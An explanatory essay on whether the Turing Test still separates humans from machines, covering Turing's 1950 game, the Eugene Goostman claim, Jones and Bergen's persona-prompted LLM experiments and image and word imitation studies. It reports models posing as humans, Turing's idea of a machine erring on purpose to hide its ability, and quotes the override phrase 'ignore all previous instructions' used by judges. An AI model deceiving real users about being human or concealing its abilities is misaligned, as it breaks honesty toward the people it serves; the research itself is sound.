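# Does the Turing Test Still Tell Humans from Machines, and What Could Replace It?

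## The imitation game and the two questions asked of it

The Turing Test is a game in which a person exchanges typed messages with hidden parties and tries to work out which of them is a machine. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, described it in 1950 and called it the imitation game. It has become the best-known test in artificial intelligence, and for most of its history no machine came close to passing it under controlled conditions. But Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that people could no longer pick out the human more often than chance when certain AI systems were given suitable instructions.

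### Turing's game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but abandoned it almost immediately. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and if those had to come from ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced it with a question about a parlour game.

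In the first version of the game, all the players are human. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. Asked about his hair, he might say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the real woman does little good, since the man can type the same thing.

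Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before if a machine took the man's part. Some readers have concluded that the machine is supposed to impersonate a woman. Jack Copeland, who wrote an introduction to Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely, because later in the paper Turing gives the other part to a man, and in later remarks he spoke of a machine pretending to be a man or imitating a brain. In the version that became standard, a machine and a human both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The interrogator is now usually called the "judge", and the hidden parties are called "witnesses", a word Turing used for them.

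All communication is typed so that voices cannot give the players away. Turing also wanted to separate a person's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh to make it more human, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The conversation can cover almost any subject. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the solution to a chess position and the sum of 34957 and 70764.

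The imagined witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering the last question with 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. Even in 1950, then, humanlikeness, meaning how closely behaviour matches what people expect of a human, was distinct from capability, since a machine had to hide some of its ability to play well.

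### A forecast without a pass mark

Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes.

The judge would therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing by coin toss. A machine could fulfil this prediction even if judges caught it more often than not, which is a much weaker standard than being indistinguishable from a person. Turing presented the prediction as his own belief and argued that conjectures are useful as long as nobody confuses them with proved facts.

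Many people have nonetheless read Turing's prediction as the rule for passing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Graham Oppy and David Dowe distinguish the prediction, which fixes the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges, from the test, in which all three can be adjusted. Diane Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, adds that Turing never said how many games a machine should play, or even that the game must have a time limit. She also reports that in 1952 he expected a machine to need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted test. If he had meant the 70% figure as the pass mark, he would have been moving the date from about 2000 to 2052 or later without explanation. It seems more natural to suppose that he had two different achievements in mind, though he may have become more cautious in those two years.

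Turing gave no scoring rule, and writers still disagree about how to score the game. Proudfoot describes three approaches. Some writers use the numbers in Turing's forecast. Others compare the judge's errors with those in the man-woman game. The wording of Turing's question suggests this comparison, and Copeland takes it to be the scoring procedure. A third group tests whether the machine does better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human. Jones and Bergen use a version of this third approach, in which a machine passes if judges do not identify the human more often than chance. They measure the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

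### One witness or two

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test, in which the judge questions a human and a machine side by side and must say which is the human. The simpler two-party test, in which the judge questions one witness and must say whether it is human, also goes back to Turing. In the 1950 paper he mentions playing "with the player B omitted" and likens it to an oral examination that checks whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. In the 1952 BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that would judge many times, sometimes facing a man and sometimes a machine.

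Turing worried that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled would answer "machine" every time without proper thought, as Proudfoot recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

The opposite habit, calling every witness human, causes just as much trouble. In a two-party test, a judge who does this gives any machine a perfect score, which means nothing until we know how often the same judge calls real people human. In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and has to choose which.

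Jones and Bergen give this as one reason why the three-party test is likely to be harder for the machine. The other is that the judge can compare the machine with a real person answering at the same time, while a judge with a single witness has only a mental picture of how people talk. A slightly stilted reply may seem human enough on its own but much less so next to a person's reply. The two formats also support different conclusions. Doing well with one witness shows that people easily mistake the machine for a human. If the machine wins 50% of the time with two witnesses, those judges could not tell it from a human in conversations of that length.

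### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

People were crediting computers with abilities they lacked long before any machine could manage this. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist. It searched what the user typed for keywords and followed hand-written rules to turn the user's own words back into a question or a prompt to continue. It had almost no information about the world, but some users still had the impression that it was listening. The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding is now called the "ELIZA effect". It matters for any version of the imitation game because the game relies on human judges, who are prone to it.

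Regular contests began in 1991 with the Loebner Prize, which the American inventor Hugh Loebner funded and which ran until 2019. Each year it rewarded the program that the judges found most humanlike, even if it was unconvincing. Oppy and Dowe write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the transcripts show judges easily detecting the programs with questions that were not very subtle. The programs' designers were mostly competing for the minor prize for best of the year, and prominent researchers regarded the contest as an embarrassment to their field. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber compared using chatbots to fool ever more naive people to attempting powered flight by jumping higher and higher on a pogo stick.

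The most famous claim of success came from a separate competition, which the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. The university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that the program Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa and convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The announcement put the pass mark at 30%.

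The organisers give a fuller account in *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015). The test used a proper three-party design, and every judge met Goostman once, alongside a hidden human. Twenty judges correctly identified it as a machine and ten did not. Judges could mark a witness as "unsure", and the paper counts a game as a success for the program if the judge failed to identify it correctly, even if the judge did not believe it was human. One of those ten judges, an actress and writer, asked what it had eaten for breakfast. Goostman refused to answer "such a provocative question" and asked about her job.

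Critics rejected the claim within days, mainly because Turing had never set a pass mark. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, pointed out that the 30% figure was only Turing's guess about the year 2000. According to Imperial's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he also objected that human-level AI would require much longer conversations. The same page mentions PARRY, a 1972 chatbot that imitated a patient with schizophrenia and fooled 48% of psychiatrists. If 30% were enough, PARRY had passed the test more than forty years earlier. Another program, PC Therapist, fooled half its judges in 1991.

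The sample was also very small. With ten successes in 30 games, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 51%, so the result could not show that an average judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Oppy and Dowe make the same complaint about the earlier one-off successes.

The program Eugene Goostman posed as a boy writing in a second language, which gave it an excuse for odd grammar and for not knowing things. Vladimir Veselov, who led its development, said that Goostman's age made its ignorance reasonable, and the organisers had told judges that some of the hidden humans might be children. But the excuse doesn't cover all of its mistakes. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes asking a version available online how many legs a camel has. It replied, "Something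 between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and later gave the same answer for an ant. It also could not say whether a shoebox was bigger than Mount Everest. Veselov said that the conditions of the contest had made the task easier and that there had been "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

I find the camel more damaging than the statistics.

### Language models and benchmarks

ELIZA and its descendants used rules and stock replies written by people. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-5 or Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text how to produce language, usually with further training on feedback about its answers. It composes each message afresh, using the conversation so far and a prompt, which contains written instructions for how to behave.

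An LLM's performance in the imitation game depends heavily on its prompt. Jones and Bergen note that with no instructions at all, an LLM would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Experimenters therefore often give it a persona prompt, which describes the sort of person to pretend to be. Jones and Bergen's prompt called for a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This somewhat resembles Goostman's trick, but Goostman's age excused how little it knew, whereas a modern LLM has to hide that it knows far more than any one person.

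Researchers normally measure LLMs with benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as language problems with known answers. Every system gets the same questions, so the scores are easy to compare and reproduce. But because the questions are fixed, a model's training text may have included them or similar ones, and the model may score well through memory or some shortcut. A judge in the imitation game can ask anything and follow up on answers that seem weak. But the result then depends on who the judges are and what they expect of people and machines, and both the judges and their expectations change over time.

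### Two questions

Oppy and Dowe divide the debate into an empirical part and a conceptual part. The empirical question is whether judges can still tell a human from a machine. Experimenters can answer it by running enough games and counting how often judges are right, but the answer holds only for the judges, machine, prompt and conversation length they tested. It can also go out of date, since machines improve and judges may learn what to look for.

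The conceptual question, which more games will not settle, is whether a machine is intelligent if judges cannot tell it from a human. Turing claimed less than people often suppose. He offered success in the game as a criterion for thinking and, as Proudfoot stresses in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, expressly declined to define it. On her reading, doing well is sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could lose. A machine that refused on moral grounds to lie could also lose, because a judge would only have to ask whether it was a machine.

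Failing the test therefore proves little about intelligence, and the real disagreement is over what passing proves. If a long and searching conversation draws on most of what we mean by intelligence, passing is good evidence that a machine is intelligent. But if judges decide mainly on tone and typing style, or fall for the ELIZA effect, the result is evidence about the judges rather than the machine's intelligence. Jones and Bergen, whose experiments produced the 2026 pass, suggest that the game measures humanlikeness, of which intelligence is only one part.

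## Conversation experiments: can judges still pick out the human?

The 2026 pass is based on three experiments. Jones and Bergen preregistered each one, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data so that they could not pick a favorable test afterwards. They assigned witnesses to judges at random and included one machine that they expected to fail. In the first two experiments, games lasted up to five minutes, and the participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In the third experiment, games could last up to 15 minutes.

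### The five-minute games

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app. Nobody could send two messages in a row or type more than 300 characters at once, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that judges could not identify it by its speed. When the time ran out, or earlier if they felt ready, judges chose one witness as the human, rated their confidence and typed a reason. They did not learn whether they were right. The two experiments produced 1,023 usable games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

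Four systems played the machine. GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta were the main candidates, while ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, served as baselines. GPT-4.5 and Llama were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing Test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the rules of the game, recent news and a few facts that the human players would know, such as what Prolific was paying them. The persona prompt added instructions to play the introverted young person who used slang. GPT-4o received only the basic prompt.

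| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person in almost three out of four games when it used the persona, but in just over a third when it didn't. Without the persona, its lead over ELIZA was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

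Every machine did worse when the judges were undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common and could ask each other about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, but they did better than the Prolific workers with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. They still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

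### What the win rates prove

On Prolific, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 111 of 147 games. If the judges had been guessing at random, it would have won about half, or 73.5. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count typically strays from its average, is the square root of 147 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6.06. GPT-4.5 won 37.5 more games than expected, which is 6.2 standard deviations. Random guessing would produce 111 or more wins less than once in a hundred million experiments.

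Jones and Bergen report 5.87 instead of 6.2 because they used the logarithm of the odds, but the conclusion is the same. The 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 68% to 82%. Each judge also played only one game against this witness, so a few gullible people could not have produced the result by being fooled repeatedly.

Llama's result with the undergraduates is much less secure. The model won 49 of 108 games, five fewer than half. Judges guessing at random would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant, and Jones and Bergen count the result as a pass. But the confidence interval for Llama's win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so these judges may have been guessing, or they may have really been able to pick out the human in as many as 64% of games.

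Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and small experiments can easily miss a real one. If judges catch a machine 70% of the time, its win rate in a ten-game experiment would be significantly below 50% only about 15% of the time. The machine would "pass" the other 85% of such experiments.

Jones and Bergen accept a pass only if the same judges can identify ELIZA as a machine, which they did in both groups. This rules out inattentive judges and an experiment too small to detect anything. It doesn't rule out a small difference between a person and a machine that passes, because the gap between a person and ELIZA is so large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that judges were right 55% of the time, an experiment would need roughly 780 games against a single machine, and GPT-4.5 with the persona played 254.

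A win rate of 73% avoids that problem but creates another. If two witnesses are indistinguishable, judges should choose each of them half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes this point in criticising how researchers score these tests, and argues that a machine should never outperform humans and that 50% is the best possible score. Judges who are wrong 73% of the time must be responding to some real difference between the witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, since reversing every verdict would correctly identify the human 73% of the time.

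Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too. If two humans competed as witnesses, one might regularly beat the other because of personality or manner, and a successful machine only has to seem more human than most of its opponents. This explains how a machine can score above 50%, but it also means accepting that GPT-4.5 differed from the people it played against. GPT-4.5 passed in the sense that judges could not pick out the human, even though it was not indistinguishable from one.

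The distinction would matter a great deal if judges could learn from feedback. If they were told after each game which witness was human, they might notice that the relaxed, slangy one was usually the machine, and the persona would then make the machine easier to identify. Jones and Bergen list practice with feedback among the experiments still to be done.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. In 61% of games, they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In half, they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They directly asked whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and in 13% they tested whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the game's interface.

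Judges did best with methods that few of them tried. Some typed something bizarre, such as random letters or nonsense words. Others tried a "jailbreak", an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its role. It is unclear whether these methods helped or better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Models learn from a vast amount of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can imitate it.

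When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's language (27%), such as a typo or a turn of phrase, or the way the conversation flowed (23%). Many just had a feeling. The most accurate verdicts relied on how directly the witness dealt with questions or on what it didn't know. Judges who took ignorance as a sign of humanity tended to be right, so a machine's broad knowledge can count against it.

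The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), includes a few of the judges' verdicts. One judge was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 (witness A) was the human and B was the machine, and wrote, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." Another judge was just as confident that ELIZA was the human, and explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile," apparently referring to the real human.

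Many of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it was nothing like the AI systems they knew, which they expected to be polite, so its 23% isn't purely a measure of gullibility. GPT-4.5 may have benefited from the same expectation. Knowing more about LLMs or using chatbots more often did not consistently make people better judges.

### Earlier tests with one witness

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the first very large test of language models, a two-party online game that attracted more than 1.5 million players in its first month. A player chatted with a stranger for two minutes, enough time for four or five short messages each, and then guessed whether the stranger was a person or a bot. The bots had names, jobs and personalities, and some would leave the chat if a player offended them.

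Players were right in 68% of games overall, recognising 73% of the humans and 60% of the bots. They did better than chance even though games lasted only two minutes and some human players pretended to be bots. Typos misled them. In the 26,000 conversations in which Jannai and colleagues found a comment about spelling, players caught the bot only 54.7% of the time, presumably because the designers had told some bots to make mistakes. In conversations about geopolitical conflicts, they caught it 68% of the time.

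*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a later, more controlled experiment in which 500 Prolific workers each played one five-minute game. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for actual humans.

The title overstates those results. Judges did no better than chance at identifying GPT-4, but they called real people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human. If half the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, judges would have been right about 67% of the people and 46% of the machines, for an overall accuracy of 56.5%, which is poor but better than guessing. In the published version, which has the same title, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added a group of undergraduates and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o. This time judges called the machine human 77% of the time and the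 people human 71% of the time, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of 47%.

GPT-4o got 77% in that test and 21% in the three-party games, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The formats differed, and GPT-4o was prompted to adopt a persona only in the two-party test.

### Three-party tests that the machine failed

Older models did very badly when judges could compare them directly with a person. In a study published in 2025, Restrepo Echavarría ran ten seven-minute games with ChatGPT-4, and the judges correctly identified the machine in nine. They said they could tell because its answers were more intelligent than the human's.

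Judges who were guessing would get at least nine out of ten right about 1% of the time, so these judges were probably not guessing. But ten games are too few to measure their accuracy precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test.

In a larger experiment, reported in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games, an even more lopsided result. The researchers tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. They put judges and witnesses in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, set no time limit, and ran the original man-woman game as well as the computer one.

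In the man-woman game, judges were right only 16 times out of 37 (43%). Temtsin and colleagues follow Copeland in using this result as the standard, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of it. Because 43% is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, GPT-4-Turbo would also have failed if scored against chance.

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that a machine has passed the Turing test are premature. Their experiment is good evidence about GPT-4-Turbo with their prompt, which asked for both "formal language" and frequent grammatical errors. It is much weaker evidence about later models with better prompts. Jones and Bergen's judges had little trouble telling GPT-4o from a human when it lacked a persona, so a poor score for an older model with an odd prompt is consistent with their results.

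### Does more time help the judge?

Temtsin and colleagues largely blame time limits for the conflicting results. Their judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer, and only four games ended within five minutes. They argue that a time limit pushes people towards simpler questions, and that long-winded answers can leave judges less time to ask more. Game length did not predict whether their judges were right, but the judges made only one mistake in 37 computer games, which is too few to settle whether time matters.

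Jones and Bergen tested the objection with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. Every game ran for the full 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages in each of the two conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the persona prompt instead. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Judges still could not pick out the human when the opponent was GPT-5 or Llama, though GPT-5's lead over chance was only borderline statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

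Temtsin and colleagues point out that 59% is well below GPT-4.5's earlier score, and that either the extra time or the change of model could be responsible. Llama offers a cleaner comparison, since it played on Prolific with a persona prompt both times. Its win rate dropped from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the longer ones. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence. But judges who spent longer with Llama within the five-minute games were also more accurate, so extra time probably does help somewhat. Against Llama, it seems to have moved judges from being usually wrong to doing about as well as guessing.

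In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finland, in Finnish, with even longer games. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected the machine to lose because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. They also suspected that Finns, who use AI heavily by European standards, would be good at recognising it.

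Each of the 36 people who completed the experiment judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. A judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2, and said which was human, how sure they were and why. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

The split is even, but the sample is small. Leaving out the undecided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. If Finnish judges could pick out the human 65% of the time, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in three. The experiment also didn't include ELIZA as a check on the judges. The results make it unlikely that Finns can reliably spot ChatGPT 5.2, but they can't show that Finns have no ability to do so.

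The reasons judges gave after each question are more revealing than the final score. In 23 cases, they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In the example Segersven and Henttonen print, a judge took the machine for the human because it had left out a comma and used a casual spoken verb form. Judges were right more often than wrong when they looked for known quirks and limits of language models. Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, also helped a little.

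Judges who notice real differences can still end up with an even score. These judges had some cues that worked and one that badly misled them, and the effects roughly cancelled out. If they learned that ChatGPT writes good colloquial Finnish, they might do noticeably better against the same model.

### Who gets the credit for the persona?

A human-written persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, then tested the best combinations in new games, so the selection did not inflate the 73% win rate. But that figure is for a strong model in a role that suited it, and the model might do worse in other roles.

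Temtsin and colleagues compare this sort of role with Eugene Goostman's. The prompt in the earlier two-party test told GPT-4 that it was young and "kind of sassy", did not know much and was bad at maths, which gave it similar excuses. Jones and Bergen respond that excuses are not enough in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it. This is a good but incomplete answer. Goostman's tricks made a bad conversation tolerable, and it would be hard to beat a real person 73% of the time that way. But the human witnesses had no coaching in how to seem human, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as the machine if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

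It is also unclear how much of this result is due to the model and how much to its prompt. Jones and Bergen argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Both points are reasonable, and they support the claim that the whole system passed, but they don't show that the model could work out how to pass by itself. The basic prompt told GPT-4.5 that it was in a Turing Test and what it had to do, and it still did a poor job of seeming human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes.

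The Finnish experiment suggests this may already be changing. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. The model suggested a Finnish student or worker aged between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, is sometimes evasive and has no wish to seem clever. This is close to the persona Jones and Bergen arrived at by trial and error.

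The researchers added one instruction, telling the model to make each answer about as long as the human's. That removed an obvious clue, and they acknowledge that it may have helped. They also had no comparison group without the persona, so nobody knows how much difference the model's own prompt made. Still, a model that writes its own persona and is then picked as the human about as often as the real person deserves more credit for the result than GPT-4.5 did.

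### Groups, friends and experts

Machines do not do well in every setting. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into online chat rooms, four to a room, for three-minute conversations with no set topic. Everyone, including the machines, then had to say which of the others were human. The people scored 72% and the machines 47%.

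The 72% is hard to judge because the paper describes its scoring in two ways. In the text, Di Maio and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it names every human in the room and nobody else, which a guesser would manage one time in eight. The caption to their results describes the share of correct labels, and guessing would get about half of those right. The agents also ran on small, freely available models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), compared with Llama's 405 billion. They sent about three and a half times as many messages as the humans, and their messages were more than three times as long. People in a hurry averaged 5.3 words per message and made twice as many spelling mistakes. The experiment shows that not every language model passes, but it doesn't show how a stronger model with a good persona would do in a group.

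Typing may protect machines as well. In spoken conversation, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that human judges were right about 73% of the time.

Most of the judges in these experiments were ordinary people talking to strangers, with no reward for being right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research as short, text-only and dependent on judges who did not know the witness. A judge who knows the person should be much harder to fool. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this with a machine that used ten years of private messages to imitate one of the researchers. The judges were the researcher's friends and colleagues, who had up to ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

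The judges chose the real researcher over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. Judges guessing at random would land at least that far from an even split about a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with both guessing and a fairly good ability to recognise a friend. In ten other rounds the researcher was absent, and the machine competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher. Judges chose the machine in seven of them, which is no more conclusive. The set topic was meant to prevent the most obvious tactic, which was to ask questions such as what the judge had given the researcher for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate study in which acquaintances detected imitations that worked much better on strangers.

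These experiments have made little use of money as an incentive. In a preliminary study where all the players were human, Wellyanto and colleagues offered $10 a round, which went to the impersonator if the judge was fooled and to the judge and the real person otherwise. Segersven and Henttonen raffled four €50 gift cards, but not as a reward for accuracy. No one yet knows whether judges would try harder against a strong model if money depended on their answers.

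The same is true of expertise. The Loebner Prize used expert judges and no program ever satisfied them, but it ended before the current generation of models. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded people from computer science and philosophy, who are the most likely to identify the machine, because Turing had said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines. Jones and Bergen would like to try specialists in AI or psychology as judges, to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines. So far, the evidence that machines can pass comes from tests with lay judges and models no newer than ChatGPT 5.2.

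## Imitation tests with images, word tasks and live video

A conversation draws on many abilities at once, so it is hard to tell which one revealed a machine. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, split imitation into six tasks. Three used language (image captioning, word association and conversation) and three used vision (colour estimation, object detection and attention prediction). The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

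The researchers call the tests "Turing-like" because most of the judges never spoke to a witness. The format was a two-party test without questions, in which a judge saw one finished answer and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine. Half the answers were human, and judges did not learn whether they were right.

The study first appeared as a preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, November 2022), and many of the systems tested date from around then or earlier. The detailed results below come from the preprint's September 2025 revision, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, which has the same totals as the published study.

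| Task | Human answers that judges called human | Machine answers that judges called human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | 67% | 54% | 13 points |
| Word association | 58% | 53% | 5 points |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 13 points |
| Colour estimation | 55% | 39% | 16 points |
| Object detection | 53% | 37% | 16 points |
| Attention prediction | 63% | 50% | 13 points |

If judges could not tell people from machines at all, the two percentages in each row would be equal. Judges' overall accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between these percentages, so it ranged from 52.5% for word association to 58% for colours and objects, which is slightly better than guessing.

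### Captions and single words

In the captioning task, the judge saw a photograph and a short description of it. Judges called 67% of the captions by real people human, compared with 63% of those from a model named BLIP and 40% of those from another model, ClipCap.

The people who wrote captions had to use at least six words, avoid spelling mistakes and special characters, and leave out proper names, unimportant details and guesses about what someone in the picture might be saying. These rules removed a lot of what might have marked a caption as human, including the typos that judges in other experiments relied on. The machines probably succeeded partly because the rules made people write like captioning software.

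In the word association task, judges saw a cue word and a one-word answer from a person or a machine. They labelled as human 59% of the answers from the best system, a version of GPT-3, and only 58% of the answers from people. Matching people on this task is a modest achievement, because one word contains very little information about who chose it.

### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

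In the conversation task, judges read transcripts of up to 24 messages and classified each speaker. They called the speakers human 64% of the time when two people were talking and 57% of the time when two machines were. They called Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine, above the 64% for two people, but only 49% of the time when it talked to a person. The person in the transcript seems to have given judges a point of comparison, as in a three-party test.

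The researchers generated new conversations when GPT-3 got stuck repeating itself or stopped early, and they shortened long replies from newer models. These changes are reasonable for studying whether a decent transcript can fool a reader, but they hide failures that would have ended a live game.

They also ran a small live test, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 side by side. The judges were right in all ten conversations, but these averaged only 2.5 exchanges, and in three of them the person was pretending to be the machine. With so few conversations, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%. GPT-3.5's refusals also tended to include a statement that it was an AI, which made it fairly easy to identify.

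Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the live test with 28 new participants and a version of Llama 3 without its safeguards. This time the judges made some mistakes over 188 trials, but they did better in conversations with more exchanges. This fits the weak evidence from Jones and Bergen's longer games that time helps the judge. The earlier perfect score against GPT-3.5 is little evidence of how well judges would do against later models such as GPT-4.5, which won 73% of its three-party games.

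### Colours, objects and eye movements

The gap was widest in two of the vision tasks. For colour estimation, people and machines picked the dominant colour of a photograph from a list of 11. Judges thought a human had given the answer 42% of the time when it came from Google's image software, and 55% of the time when it came from a person. People tend to judge a scene as a whole, and their answer may differ from the one a program gets by counting pixels. Even so, a program that does little more than group pixels by colour fooled judges 34% of the time.

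For object detection, answers were three single words describing the picture. Facebook's Detectron system fooled judges 49% of the time, only four points below the figure for people. The next best system did so 35% of the time. The 16-point gap therefore averages one good imitator with several poor ones.

In the attention task, judges watched yellow circles jump around a picture to show where a person or a program had looked. The viewer was searching for a particular object in some trials and just looking in others. Judges took the best program's eye movements for human 57% of the time, compared with 63% for real human eye movements.

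However, the judges probably didn't know what human eye movements look like. As a check, the researchers took eye movements that people had made while looking at one picture and placed them over a different one. The judges' accuracy was 50%, compared with 82% when the circle stayed on one random spot. They could spot something absurd, but apparently not whether the movements had anything to do with the picture. So a machine can pass this kind of test without being a very good imitator.

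All these figures pool old and new systems. The researchers also tried a general model, GPT-4o, on all six tasks without training it for any of them. Judges' accuracy against it ranged from 44% for objects to 56% for eye movements. At 44%, judges were wrong more often than right, so GPT-4o's lists of objects may have looked a little more human than people's lists did.

### When the judge is a machine

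Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers called support vector machines, not chatbots. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers, using a language model for text and screen coordinates for eye movements. They then trained the classifier on many answers correctly labelled as human or machine, and it found the boundary that best separated the two groups. Finally, they tested it on answers it had not been trained on.

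For captions, the classifier correctly identified 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine answers without seeing the photographs. Its average was 77.5%, compared with 56.5% for human judges. It averaged 81% for objects and 79.5% for eye movements. In the conversation task, it averaged 66% from single sentences, while human judges who could read the whole exchange averaged 56.5%. Blenderbot was the chatbot that the classifier most easily identified as a machine, although human judges found it the hardest to identify.

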